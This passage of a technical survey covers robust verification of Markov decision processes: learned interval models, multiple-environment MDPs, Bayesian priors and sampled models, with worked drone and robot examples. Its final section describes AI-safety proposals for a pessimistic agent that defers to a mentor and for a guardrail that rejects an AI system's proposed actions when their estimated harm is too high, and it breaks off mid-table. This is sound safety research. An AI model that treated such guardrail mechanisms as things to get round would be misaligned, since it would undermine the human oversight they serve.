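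In another experiment, the researchers swapped the transition probabilities of the chain after 100 to 100,000 runs. They limited the strength of the old intervals, in one version to between 20 and 30 observations. Of the methods tested, only the linear update found the optimal policy both before and after the change, and it adapted faster with a lower limit. The researchers left out PAC intervals because their guarantee is meaningless when the distribution changes.

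The limit also makes the intervals less precise. If everything learned before the latest batch counts for at most 30 observations, the method cannot retain enough evidence to distinguish a crash probability of 0.002 from one of 0.005. The method suits environments where the change is large compared with the precision needed, as in the chain, where the main probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05.

### Learning shared parameters

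When several transitions depend on the same unknown quantity, data about one can narrow the interval for another. Schnitzer and colleagues start from a parametric MDP, compute an interval for each of its probability formulas as before, and keep only the parameter values that put every formula within its interval.

For the two gates with probabilities x and 1 − x, suppose the data give [0.3, 0.5] for the first gate and [0.4, 0.6] for the second. The second interval implies that x is between 0.4 and 0.6, so together they leave x in [0.4, 0.5]. There are then three ways to calculate the worst case for passing both gates:

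| What nature may choose | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Any values in the two original intervals | 0.3 · 0.4 = 0.12 |
| A separate x in [0.4, 0.5] for each gate | 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.20 |
| One x in [0.4, 0.5] for both gates | 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.24 |

The calculation with a single x is too hard in general, so Schnitzer and colleagues use approximations that let nature choose separately at each state and action. One approximation computes the lowest and highest value of each formula over the remaining parameter values, which gives an ordinary interval MDP with narrower intervals. If the formulas multiply parameters together, the program replaces each product with linear bounds that contain it.

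In one experiment, they sampled 100,000 runs from each test model and set the confidence at 99.9%. The baseline already pooled the data for transitions with identical formulas. The table shows the bounds that each method gave for the value of the policy that is optimal in the true model:

| Model | Pooled intervals | Intervals narrowed through shared parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 5,463 states | 0.67 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
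| Betting game, 13,500 states | 14.4 to 65.3 | 25.8 to 28.7 |
| Mars rover, 191,868 states | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |

The aircraft and rover figures are probabilities, and the betting figures are expected rewards. For the rover, the pooled intervals gave no useful guarantee. Narrowing them increased the total time only from 92 to 115 seconds. The method is less practical when a model has very many different formulas, and it exceeded the two-hour limit on a betting model with 185,209 formulas.

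The better bounds depend on the formulas being correct, and the data can sometimes show that they are not. If the first gate's interval were [0.3, 0.4] and the second's [0.3, 0.5], no x would satisfy both and the set would be empty. Treating the intervals separately would not reveal this conflict. When the formulas are correct, the set is empty with probability at most δ, so an empty set is evidence against them. But wrong formulas can also leave a non-empty set, and then the guarantee may be false without any warning.

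### Systems with continuous states

A drone's position and speed are real numbers, so it has infinitely many possible states. The engineer can divide the possible values into a grid of regions and treat each region as one state. The probability of moving from one region to another depends on where in the first region the drone starts. An interval from the lowest to the highest of these probabilities covers every starting point.

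The same interval can also cover ignorance about the drone. In *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Badings, Romao and colleagues study systems that have both random noise and uncertain parameters, including a drone whose mass is known only to lie in a range. A simplified example shows how the two sources of uncertainty combine. Suppose that a command moves a drone of mass m forward by 1/m, and that the wind then shifts it by a random distance, uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. The target region is [1, 2]. The probability of landing there is as follows:

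| Starting region | Mass exactly 1 | Mass between 0.8 and 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0.5, 1] | [0.25, 1] |
| [0.4, 0.6] | [0.9, 1] | [0.65, 1] |
| The single point 0.5 | 1 | [0.75, 1] |

A finer grid removes the error caused by grouping different positions together, but the interval can't become narrower than [0.75, 1] until someone weighs the drone. The interval MDP also allows the mass to change at each step, which is safe but too cautious because the real mass is fixed.

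If the engineer does not know the equations of motion either, the program can learn them from data. *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2022) uses recorded states, actions and noisy measurements of the next state. Gaussian process regression fits a function to these data and gives larger uncertainties where measurements are sparse. Like the unknown mass, the possible error of the fitted function enlarges the area where the next state may be and therefore widens the intervals.

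The program divides the starting regions into those from which the system definitely meets the requirement, those from which it definitely does not, and those that remain undecided. The first two results depend on assumptions that cannot be fully checked from the data. The measurement noise must be independent from one step to the next, and very large errors must be rare. The true function must also be smooth, meaning that a certain measure of its variation stays below a known limit. If the wind changes abruptly behind the corner of a building, measurements on either side may suggest a gentle change, and the calculated error may be too small.

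### Whether the data are independent and representative

Hoeffding's inequality and the Clopper–Pearson interval require independent samples from the same distribution. Suppose again that half of all days are windy and that the drone crosses each segment with probability 1 on calm days and 0.996 on windy days. The operator records 1,000 crossings on each of ten days and computes a 99% Clopper–Pearson interval for the long-run average, which is 0.998.

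If two of the ten days are windy, the operator will see about eight crashes, and the interval will lie entirely above 0.998. If eight days are windy, the crash count will probably be too high. Over all combinations of days, the interval misses the true average about 14% of the time, instead of at most 1%. Recording more crossings on the same ten days makes misses more likely, because the interval narrows around the average for those days, which equals the long-run average only if exactly five of them were windy.

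The data can also be biased when people decide whether to act based on something the model leaves out, such as the weather. Suppose a pilot takes the windy route only when the weather looks calm. The log may then contain 6,905 crossings without a crash, which seems to show that the crash probability is below 0.001. But an automatic controller might also take this route on windy days, when the probability is 0.004. Choosing actions based on earlier results, as the exploration methods above do, does not cause this bias, because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

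An operator can check for some of these problems by comparing the crash rates on different days. If nearly all the crashes happen on a few days, the crossings are not independent, and a model that includes the wind would be better. For a fixed route, the operator can also make one flight on each of many randomly chosen days and record only whether it arrives. This estimates the true arrival probability of 0.835, rather than the 0.819 from the model without wind, but it provides only one sample per day, so 6,905 independent flights would take almost 19 years.

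Even with independent data, the error δ covers only the chance of an unrepresentative sample. It does not cover a move to a windier site, so a 99.9% guarantee based on data from one valley gives no confidence level for another valley.

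## Finite sets of candidate models

Sometimes an engineer can list the possible environments. Suppose a robot has to leave a building with two doors. One of them is locked, but nobody knows which. Each of the two possibilities is a fully specified model.

Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, introduced a formal model for this kind of ignorance. A multiple-environment MDP, or MEMDP, is a finite list of candidate models M₁, …, Mₖ with the same states and actions but different transition functions. One candidate is true for the whole run. The agent sees the current state but not which candidate is true, so a single policy π has to do well in all of them. For a property φ, the robust value is

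sup_π minᵢ Pᵢ(φ under π)

where Pᵢ is the probability in candidate Mᵢ. The supremum, sup, is the limit that policies can approach, whether or not any policy attains it.

Raskin and Sankur give the example of a treatment guideline for two populations of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart beforehand. The guideline may depend on how a patient responded to earlier treatment, but it must work well for both populations.

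### How a list differs from intervals

In an interval MDP for the robot, each door would open with a probability in [0, 1]. Nature could then lock both doors, so the robust value would be 0. In the MEMDP, the robot tries one door and, if it is locked, goes to the other, so it gets out with probability 1 in both candidates.

The MEMDP gives a better guarantee because a failure at one door shows that the other is open. Raskin and Sankur argue that models that treat nature's choices as independent ignore such information and so tend to be too pessimistic. *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin, 2026) contrasts the static uncertainty of an MEMDP with the dynamic uncertainty of robust MDPs, where the agent has no fixed model to learn.

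A list also leaves out the values between its candidates, whereas an interval includes them, along with every mixture of two allowed distributions. Suppose a requirement is met if two attempts have the same outcome, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 in one candidate and 0.9 in the other. Both candidates meet the requirement with probability 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. If the true probability of success is 0.5, that probability drops to 0.5. A short list therefore suits separate alternatives, such as which door is locked. For a continuous quantity such as wind strength, the engineer needs a reason to believe the values in between are no worse.

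### Three small examples

For reachability in an ordinary MDP, the best policy needs neither memory nor randomness. Raskin and Sankur use three small models to show that an MEMDP may need both, and that a best policy may not exist. The robot and its doors can illustrate all three.

Suppose first that the robot has time to try only one door. If it always tries the same door, it fails in the candidate where that door is locked, so its guaranteed probability of getting out is 0. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin, it gets out with probability 1/2 in both candidates. No policy can guarantee more, because a robot that goes left with probability q succeeds with probability q in one candidate and 1 − q in the other, and the smaller of these is at most 1/2.

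In the next example, the robot can watch a lamp before it chooses, but it does not control for how long. At each step, the lamp shows green or red, or the robot has to stop watching and pick a door:

| What happens at each step | Left door open | Right door open |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Red | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The robot must choose | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A history with g green and r red signals is 2^(g−r) times as likely when the left door is open as when the right one is. The robot should therefore go left if it has seen more green signals, right if it has seen more red ones, and toss a coin if the numbers are equal. With this strategy, it gets out with probability 0.783 in both candidate models.

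This rule needs the exact difference between the two counts, which has no upper limit. Suppose the robot's counter only holds values from −10 to 10. If the robot sees 15 green signals followed by 12 red ones, the true difference is 3 and it should go left. But the counter stops at 10 and then falls to −2, so the robot goes right. Any bounded memory will confuse some histories in this way. Raskin and Sankur prove that in such a model a policy with unlimited memory can achieve probabilities that no finite-memory policy can match. This matters little in practice, because they also prove that finite-memory policies can come as close to the best result as desired.

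Now suppose the robot can watch the lamp for any length of time before choosing a door. It can make the chance of a mistake arbitrarily small by watching longer, so the robust value is 1. However, no policy succeeds with probability 1, because the robot has to choose a door eventually, and however many green signals it has seen, the same signals could have occurred with the right door open.

Researchers call a property limit-sure if policies can bring its probability as close to 1 as desired in every candidate, and almost-sure if a single policy achieves exactly 1 in every candidate. The two are equivalent for ordinary MDPs but not for MEMDPs.

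*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two card games. In both, the player repeatedly looks at the top card of a deck and shuffles it back in, and may stop at any time to make a single guess. In one game, a card is missing from the deck and the player has to name it. A player who waits until 51 different cards have appeared, which takes about 230 draws on average, always guesses correctly. This player loses only if some card in the deck never appears, which has probability 0, so the game is almost-sure winning.

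In the other game, the deck has 53 cards because one card occurs twice, and the player has to name the duplicate. The best evidence is that one card appears more often than the others, but a card that isn't the duplicate could always come up most often by chance. This game is limit-sure but not almost-sure winning.

### Revealing transitions

A transition is revealing if it is possible in some candidates but not in others, so that observing it rules out at least one candidate. For example, seeing the queen of hearts proves that it is not the missing card. The robot's failure to open a door is another example.

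A program can keep track of this information by adding it to the state. Each new state is a pair (s, K), where K is the set of candidates that are still possible. After action a leads from s to s′, the new set is

K′ = {i in K : Pᵢ(s, a, s′) > 0}

In the missing-card game, K starts with 52 candidates and loses one whenever a new card appears. K never grows, because the true candidate is fixed and any candidate under which an observed transition is impossible stays ruled out. Once only one candidate remains, the rest of the problem is an ordinary MDP.

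To decide whether the robot can reach a goal with probability 1 in every candidate, the program works from small sets K to larger ones:

1. For each revealing transition, solve the problem from the next state with the candidates that remain. Label the transition "won" if some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 in all of them, and "lost" otherwise.
2. Look for a set W of states that contains the starting state and from which, in each candidate, some policy reaches the goal or a won transition with probability 1. These policies may use only actions that avoid lost transitions and never lead to other states outside W in any candidate.
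3. If such a set exists, combine the policies into one by following each in turn for as many steps as there are states.

The combined policy works because it keeps returning to the policy designed for the true candidate, whichever candidate that is. Each of these turns has a positive chance of reaching the goal or a won transition. The other policies do no harm because they also stay in W.

In the two-door example, one policy goes to the left door and the other to the right, and neither does any damage if its door is locked. If pushing the locked door set off an alarm that sealed the building, that push would be a lost transition, and the program would report that no policy is certain to get out.

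With 20 candidates there are about a million possible sets K, and each may have to be combined with every state. Chatterjee and colleagues show that a winning policy never needs more than exponential memory. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) shows that some models require that much.

### Learning from repeated trials

If all the candidates allow the same transitions, no single observation can rule one out, as with the duplicate card. The agent has to estimate probabilities from repeated trials instead. Suppose that an event has probability d₁ in one candidate and a higher probability d₂ in the other. The agent makes n trials and chooses the candidate whose probability is closer to the observed frequency. It makes a mistake only if the frequency is off by at least half the distance between d₁ and d₂. By Hoeffding's inequality,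 the probability of this is at most ε if

n ≥ 2 ln(1/ε) / (d₂ − d₁)²

In one of Raskin's examples, the event has probability 2/3 in one candidate and 1/3 in the other. For an error of at most 1%, the formula gives n = 2 · 4.605 · 9 ≈ 82.9, so 83 trials are enough.

The argument assumes that the agent can repeat the trial as often as it likes. It can do this in what Raskin calls a common end-component, a set of states and actions in which the agent can stay forever and keep returning to every state, whichever candidate is true. If a transition in this set has different probabilities in different candidates, the agent can tell those candidates apart with as little error as it wants.

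Real trials usually carry some risk. Suppose each trial is a manoeuvre that the drone performs in the wind, with a 0.1% risk of a crash under both candidate models. Reducing the risk of choosing the wrong model to 1% takes 83 trials, and the probability of at least one crash in those trials is 1 − 0.999⁸³, or about 8%.

Better statistics reduce this cost. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious here, and an exact calculation shows that 47 trials are enough. The drone can also stop early when the evidence is clear, for example as soon as one outcome has occurred seven times more often than the other:

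| When the trials end | Number of trials | Chance of choosing the wrong model | Chance of a crash during the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number from Hoeffding's inequality | 83 | at most 1% | 8.0% |
| Fixed number from exact calculation | 47 | 0.9% | 4.6% |
| One outcome leads by seven | 21 on average | 0.8% | 2.0% |

The choice of method can determine whether the drone should learn at all. Suppose that it arrives safely if it chooses the right model and fails if it chooses the wrong one, but that another route succeeds with probability 0.95 in both models. With 83 trials, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a success probability of only 0.920 · 0.99 = 0.911, so the other route looks better. If the drone instead stops the trials when one outcome leads by seven, it succeeds with probability 0.97, so learning is better.

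The engineer can leave this decision to the verification program by including the crash in every candidate. The robust value then accounts for both the information and the risk from each trial. But a drone that may crash at each trial can't repeat the trial forever, so the trials no longer form a common end-component, and success is no longer limit-sure. The program then has to solve a harder problem, which is to calculate how high a probability of success below 1 the drone can guarantee.

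Learning which candidate is correct also takes much more data when the candidates are similar. If the drone crosses each segment of the windy route with probability 0.998 in one candidate and 0.995 in the other, telling them apart takes about a million crossings according to Hoeffding's inequality. Even a method suited to rare events needs roughly 8,000, during which the operator would lose about 16 drones in one candidate or 40 in the other. The drone therefore cannot learn which candidate is correct during a route of 100 segments. With these two candidates, the robust policy takes the sheltered route, as it did with the interval from 0.995 to 0.999.

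An agent can also learn from an event that never happens. Suppose a stuck door opens with probability 0.1 at each push in one candidate and is permanently locked in the other. If the door opens, the robot knows the first candidate is true, but no number of failed pushes can prove the second. If the robot gives up after 44 failures and goes to an exit that is open only in the second candidate, the chance that it abandons a door that would have opened is at most 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%. Raskin uses a similar example to show that common end-components are not the only places where an agent can learn.

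### How hard the problems are

Many questions about MEMDPs are complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, though possibly in exponential time. PSPACE includes all of NP, so these questions are at least as hard as the NP-hard ones mentioned earlier.

The natural comparison is with partially observable MDPs. The results for MEMDPs are the work of several groups, and Raskin collects them in his survey:

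| Question | MEMDP, any number of candidates | MEMDP, fixed number of candidates | Partially observable MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one policy reach the goal with probability 1? | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can one policy satisfy an ω-regular property with probability 1? | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial time | Undecidable |
| Can policies bring the probability as close to 1 as desired? | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial time | Undecidable |
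| What is the value, to a given precision? | Decidable | Decidable, NP-hard for two candidates | Undecidable |
| Is the exact value at least a given number? | Open | Open, NP-hard for two candidates | Undecidable |

The program can avoid using exponential memory even though there are exponentially many sets K. Observations can only shrink K, so the program can explore one chain of shrinking sets at a time and reuse the memory for the next. Van der Vegt and colleagues used this to prove the result for reachability with probability 1. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges, 2024) extended it to Rabin objectives, which can express every ω-regular property. Raskin and Sankur solved the limit-sure case for two candidates, and Chatterjee and colleagues later proved the limit-sure result for any number.

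For values below 1, Chatterjee and colleagues solve an approximate problem. Given a threshold v and a margin ε, the program must return yes if some policy guarantees at least v, and no if every policy falls short of v by more than ε in some candidate. In between, either answer is acceptable. For example, an engineer who needs a guarantee of 0.95 for a drone, with a margin of 0.01, might get a yes when the robust value is 0.945. If that is unacceptable, the engineer can test a threshold of 0.96, so that a yes ensures a value of at least 0.95.

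Their algorithm needs doubly exponential memory. Raskin reports that *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) reduces this to exponential memory through a related problem in which the candidates have probabilities. Both bounds are far too high to guarantee a practical method for large models. Raskin and Sankur prove that the original problem is NP-hard even for two candidates whose only cycles are states that a run never leaves once it enters them.

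Nobody knows whether any algorithm can always decide if the exact value reaches a threshold, even for reachability. One obstacle is that the best policy may need unlimited memory, so searching all policies of a certain size may miss it.

MEMDPs are easier than partially observable MDPs because the only hidden fact never changes. A robot that has found out which door is locked does not have to check again. In a partially observable MDP, the hidden state can change after every action, so information about it can go out of date.

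Some papers, including the one by van der Vegt and colleagues, describe MEMDPs as a subclass of partially observable MDPs. Chatterjee and colleagues disagree, because the worst-case choice of a candidate has no counterpart in a partially observable MDP. They point out that partially observable MDPs never require random choices, whereas the robot with time for only one door has to choose at random. The disagreement does not affect questions about success with probability 1, because if every candidate has positive probability, a policy succeeds with probability 1 on average exactly when it does so in each candidate.

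### Applications and extensions

Raskin describes two main uses for a finite set of candidate models. An engineer may have several possible models of the environment, or may want a controller that wins against each of several known opponents. If each opponent follows a fixed policy with finite memory, combining that policy with the system gives one candidate model per opponent.

He also mentions three applications from a 2020 paper by Chatterjee and other colleagues. A recommender system can use one candidate for each group of customers with similar behaviour. A robot navigating a maze can use one candidate for each possible layout. The third application is a parametric MDP whose parameters have finitely many possible values. Each combination of values is a candidate, so the list can grow quickly. Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges add code-breaking games such as Mastermind, in which each possible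 secret code is a candidate.

More recent work studies agents that have a list of candidate models but cannot fully see the state. In this setting, called a multi-environment POMDP, the candidates may also differ in their rewards and in how the sensors behave. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) defines a special case in which the candidates differ only in how the sensors behave, which would suit a robot that knows its building but not how reliable its camera is.

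*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) handles these models by adding the index of the true candidate to the hidden state and letting nature choose the initial distribution over these larger states. The paper also warns that when the models come from several experts and one uses larger rewards than the others, the robust policy may be biased towards that expert's model. Probabilities of reaching a goal do not have this problem, because they are on the same scale in every candidate.

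Raskin notes that multi-environment POMDPs inherit the undecidability of ordinary POMDPs when there is no limit on the number of steps. With a fixed number of steps, computing the value is PSPACE-complete, according to *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Cano and colleagues, 2026). Raskin reports that the paper's algorithm for this case outperformed the previous best in experiments.

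### Adding unlikely candidates

Adding a candidate to the list can lower the guarantee but never raise it. The robot with two doors gets out with probability 1 as long as exactly one door is locked. If the engineer adds a third candidate in which a power failure has locked both, the robust value drops to 0, however rare power failures are. Every policy then has the same worst case, so the robust value no longer distinguishes a robot that tries both doors from one that stays where it is. The engineer can leave the power failure out, but then the guarantee does not cover it. To include it without letting it alone determine the robust value, the engineer has to specify how likely it is.

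## Putting probabilities on the candidate models

Suppose the engineer estimates a 0.01 probability that a power failure has locked both doors, and a 0.495 probability for each door that it is the only one locked. A robot that tries both doors then gets out with probability 0.99, while one that stays where it is never gets out.

Probabilities that the engineer assigns to the candidates before the run are called a prior. Raskin distinguishes the prior semantics of an MEMDP, which averages over the candidates, from the universal semantics, which takes the worst one. If μ(i) is the prior probability of candidate Mᵢ, the prior value of a property φ is

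sup_π Σ μ(i) · Pᵢ(φ under π)

The sum averages the results of whole runs, and the true candidate stays the same throughout each run. Averaging the transition probabilities instead was a mistake, because it treated the robot's gate as open on some passes and closed on others in the same run.

An average can hide poor performance in an unlikely candidate. If the average probability of failure is f, the probability of failure in a candidate Mᵢ with prior probability μ(i) may be as high as f/μ(i). For example, an average of 0.001 allows a failure probability of 0.1 in a candidate with prior probability 0.01.

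### Updating the belief

As the agent observes transitions, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a belief b. After action a leads from s to s′, the new probability of candidate Mᵢ is

b′(i) = b(i) · Pᵢ(s, a, s′) / Σⱼ b(j) · Pⱼ(s, a, s′)

Raskin illustrates the update with a simpler version of the duplicate-card game. A deck has three cards of two types, and one type occurs twice. The player draws a card, returns it, and may draw again before guessing which type is the duplicate. Suppose the player's prior probability that it is type 2 is 3/4. If the first card is of type 2, the belief rises to

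(3/4 · 2/3) / (3/4 · 2/3 + 1/4 · 1/3) = 6/7

If the card is of type 1, the belief falls to 3/5.

The calculation is easier with odds. The odds start at 3 to 1 in favor of type 2 being the duplicate. Each card of type 2 doubles them, and each card of type 1 halves them. Once type 2 has appeared six more times than type 1, the odds are 192 to 1, which is a belief of about 0.995. The belief can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches it.

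Updating a belief over candidate models takes time proportional to the number of candidates, whereas an update in a general partially observable MDP can take time proportional to the square of the number of states. Raskin calls a partially observable MDP Dirac-preserving if an agent, once it knows the hidden state, always knows it afterwards. A program can check this property in polynomial time. It can also translate any model with the property into an MEMDP with a prior, although the MEMDP may be exponentially larger.

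### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

Each state of a Bayes-adaptive MDP is a pair (s, b), where s is a state of the original model and b is the current belief over the candidate models. Action a leads to (s′, b′) with probability Σ b(i) · Pᵢ(s, a, s′), where b′ is the updated belief. These are averaged transition probabilities, but they are correct here because the belief changes with each observation. After one failed attempt at the gate, the robot's belief that the gate is open drops to 0, and so does the probability that its next attempt succeeds.

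The result is an MDP with known probabilities, so an optimal policy for it also makes the best use of information. In the card game, a player who guesses immediately is right with probability 0.75. One draw does not improve this, because the player would still guess type 2 after either card. Two draws raise the probability to 7/9, or about 0.778, because two cards of type 1 would change the guess. If each draw carried a small penalty, a program that planned only one draw ahead would guess immediately and miss this gain.

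The difficulty is the number of possible beliefs. In the card game, n draws can lead to n + 1 different beliefs, and n has no limit. If an action has ten possible outcomes and the agent repeats it 100 times, the outcomes can be tallied in about 4.3 trillion ways, and each tally may give a different belief. When an unknown probability can take any value in a range, the belief is a density over that range, and even storing it may require an approximation.

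Operations researchers study a similar model, the multi-model MDP, which Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2021) introduced in *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*. It has a finite list of weighted models, and the aim is to find one policy with the best weighted average performance across them. A typical use is writing a medical guideline when published studies give different estimates of patients' risks. The paper considers policies that use the history as well as policies that depend only on the current state and time. The second kind doesn't require tracking a belief over the models and is easier for doctors to follow, but finding the best such policy is still NP-hard.

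### The worst case as the least favourable prior

The worst-case value of an MEMDP is closely related to its prior values. For every ω-regular property, *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* proves that

sup_π minᵢ Pᵢ(φ under π) = inf_μ sup_π Σ μ(i) · Pᵢ(φ under π)

On the left, the designer commits to a policy and nature then picks the worst candidate for it. On the right, nature commits to a prior and the designer then picks the best policy for it. Both orders give the same value, so choosing second is no advantage. The worst-case value is therefore the lowest optimal value over all priors.

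One direction of the proof is easy, because a policy that achieves at least v in every candidate also achieves at least v on average, whatever the prior. The other direction uses a generalisation of von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies because the number of candidates is finite. The theorem lets the designer pick a policy at random before the run, and the paper then shows that a single policy can achieve the same probabilities by randomising its actions during the run.

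For example, suppose exactly one of the robot's two doors is open and it has time to try only one. Before choosing, it sees a lamp once. The lamp is green with probability 0.9 if the left door is open and 0.4 if the right door is open. Following the lamp means going left on green and right on red:

| Prior probability that the left door is open | Best policy | Prior value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Always go right | 0.80 |
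| 0.3 | Always go right | 0.70 |
| 4/13 (about 0.308) | Either | 0.692 |
| 0.4 | Follow the lamp | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | Follow the lamp | 0.75 |

The lowest value over all priors is 9/13, or about 0.692. The robot can guarantee exactly this much without a prior by following the lamp with probability 10/13 and otherwise going right. It then succeeds with probability 9/13 whichever door is open.

The same table shows how a program can approximate the worst-case value. If it computes the prior value only for priors spaced 0.1 apart, the lowest result is 0.70. The values for two priors differ by at most half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. By that measure, every prior here is within 0.05 of one the program checks, so 0.70 is at most 0.05 above the true worst-case value.

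To compute the value for one prior, the algorithm works through smaller and smaller sets of candidates:

1. If only one candidate has a positive probability, solve it as an ordinary MDP.
2. If the least likely candidate's probability is below a small limit, or the run has already included enough informative steps, drop that candidate and solve the problem for the rest.
3. Otherwise, compute the value after each possible outcome of the next informative step, using the updated belief, and combine these values by solving an ordinary MDP.

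A step is informative if its outcomes have different probabilities in different candidates. Other steps leave the belief unchanged. Enough informative steps will very probably reduce some candidate's probability to almost 0, whatever the policy. Dropping a candidate with probability 0.005 changes the value by at most 0.005, so the program can keep the total error within the chosen limit.

The number of priors on the grid grows exponentially with the number of candidates. The method avoids the doubly exponential memory of earlier work by going through the priors one at a time and reusing memory. With two candidates, the program doesn't need to check the whole grid, because the value can't fall again once it has started to rise along the range of priors. Comparing the values at two points therefore lets the program discard a third of the range.

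### Verifying a sample of models

A quantity such as wind strength has infinitely many possible values, so the engineer cannot list all the models. If each day's wind comes from a probability distribution, the engineer can instead draw models from that distribution and verify each one.

The calculation is the same as for a series of trials without a failure, except that each trial is a whole model. If a fraction ε of the distribution fails the requirement, N independently drawn models all pass with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. For N = 1,000, this probability is below 0.01 whenever ε is greater than 1 − 0.01^(1/1000) ≈ 0.0046. If all 1,000 models pass, the engineer can therefore state with 99% confidence that at most about 0.46% of the distribution fails. The number of models needed does not depend on how many parameters or states each model has.

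The engineer does not have to know the distribution either, but the samples must come from the same distribution as the conditions the drone will fly in. If they come from a simulator with an invented distribution of winds, the result applies only to the simulator. The result also does not show how badly the drone performs in the models where it fails. If each model represents a day's weather, 0.46% is one or two days a year, and the drone might crash on every flight those days.

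### One policy for all conditions

A model can pass this test in two different ways. Suppose that an east wind gives the northern route a success probability of 0.95 and the southern route 0.5, and that a west wind reverses these figures. If the requirement is 0.9, the engineer can find a suitable policy for every sampled model. But a drone that cannot sense the wind needs one policy for both conditions, and none meets the requirement in both. Tossing a coin to choose the route gives only 0.725. The two claims differ in the order of choice:

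- Policy chosen after the conditions are seen: for nearly every model, some policy meets the requirement.
- One fixed policy: some policy meets the requirement in nearly every model.

In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) provide a guarantee for a fixed policy. They note that an earlier sampling method by Badings and colleagues showed only that a suitable policy exists for each model. That method also required full knowledge of every sampled model. Schnitzer and colleagues assume that the engineer can only observe runs in each sampled environment, as when someone flies a drone on a new day without knowing the exact wind.

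The method splits the sampled environments into a training set and a verification set. The engineer uses the training set to choose a policy, either by merging the intervals learned from all the training environments or by reinforcement learning that aims for good worst-case performance. The engineer then fixes the policy and learns a separate interval MDP for each verification environment. The policy's lowest robust value across these interval MDPs is the performance guarantee. The two sets must be separate because a policy chosen to do well in certain environments would probably do better there than in new ones.

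Some of the learned intervals may be wrong. Most of the experiments used 300 verification environments, and the intervals for each had at most a 0.0001 probability of error. The chance of at least one error could be almost 3%, more than the 1% that Schnitzer and colleagues allowed for the whole result. They therefore allow for a few wrong interval MDPs by counting those environments as possible failures. This raises the bound on the risk, which is the probability that a new environment gives a result below the guarantee.

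The table shows the probabilities of success in three of the six test problems:

| Model | Lowest true value in the sampled environments | Guaranteed value | Bound on the risk | Observed in 1,000 new environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 0.711 | 0.710 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.595 | 0.590 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 0.785 | 0.777 | 2.7% | 0.4% |

With 300 fully known models, the simple formula would give a risk of 1.5%, so learning the models from runs adds relatively little risk here. However, these results used up to a million runs in each environment, which is feasible in a simulator but not with a real drone. With fewer runs, the intervals would be wider and the guaranteed values lower.

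The engineer can also ignore the worst few samples to get a higher guarantee at a higher risk. Ignoring five of the 300 raises the bound on the risk to 5.2%, and ignoring ten raises it to 7.5%. For the drone, the observed risks were 2.3% and 5.7%.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

Two proposals from AI safety combine a prior with a worst case. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent with a prior over a possibly infinite list of world-models, which may depend on the whole history and need not be MDPs. At each step, the agent selects models in order of current probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a limit β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across the selected models. If four models have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03 and β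 is 0.95, the agent plans for the worst of the first three.

Such an agent would avoid exploring, so it can let a mentor, who may be a human, make individual decisions. It does so when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward than the agent would, or when the agent's own worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help falls towards 0.

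Their safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, even if the designers cannot describe it. With at least the following probability, the agent never causes E for the first time, although the mentor might:

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

The prior probability of the true world-model is w. The value c comes from comparing the true model with a second one that matches it until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, both models fit the observations equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its initial value, c. The true model's probability is also unlikely to fall far below w. If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore keeps the second model in its set, and causing E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then chooses something else or asks the mentor.

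β may have to be very close to 1. If the true model has a prior probability of 0.01 and c is 0.1, β has to be 0.99999 to keep the failure probability to at most 1%. If the prior probability is instead one in a million, 1 − β has to be a billionth.

Above all, the theorem assumes that the true model is on the list with a positive prior probability. The list must also include the model that predicts zero reward after E, so Cohen and Hutter include every model up to a certain computational complexity. They also assume that real rewards always stay above some positive minimum. Their results on the mentor require the mentor's policy to be among those the agent considers possible. They note that letting the mentor act for a period before the agent takes over could raise the true model's probability. They have no practical algorithm for a powerful version of the agent, and their results on the agent's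 performance hold only in the limit.

### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes. The prior covers theories about the world, each of which gives a probability of harm for the action. The guardrail computes an upper bound on the probability of harm and rejects the action if the bound exceeds a threshold.

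The guardrail ranks the theories by their current probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The highest probability of harm among the remaining theories is the bound. With α = 0.1, it keeps the first three of these four theories:

| Current probability of theory | Share of the running total | Probability of harm |
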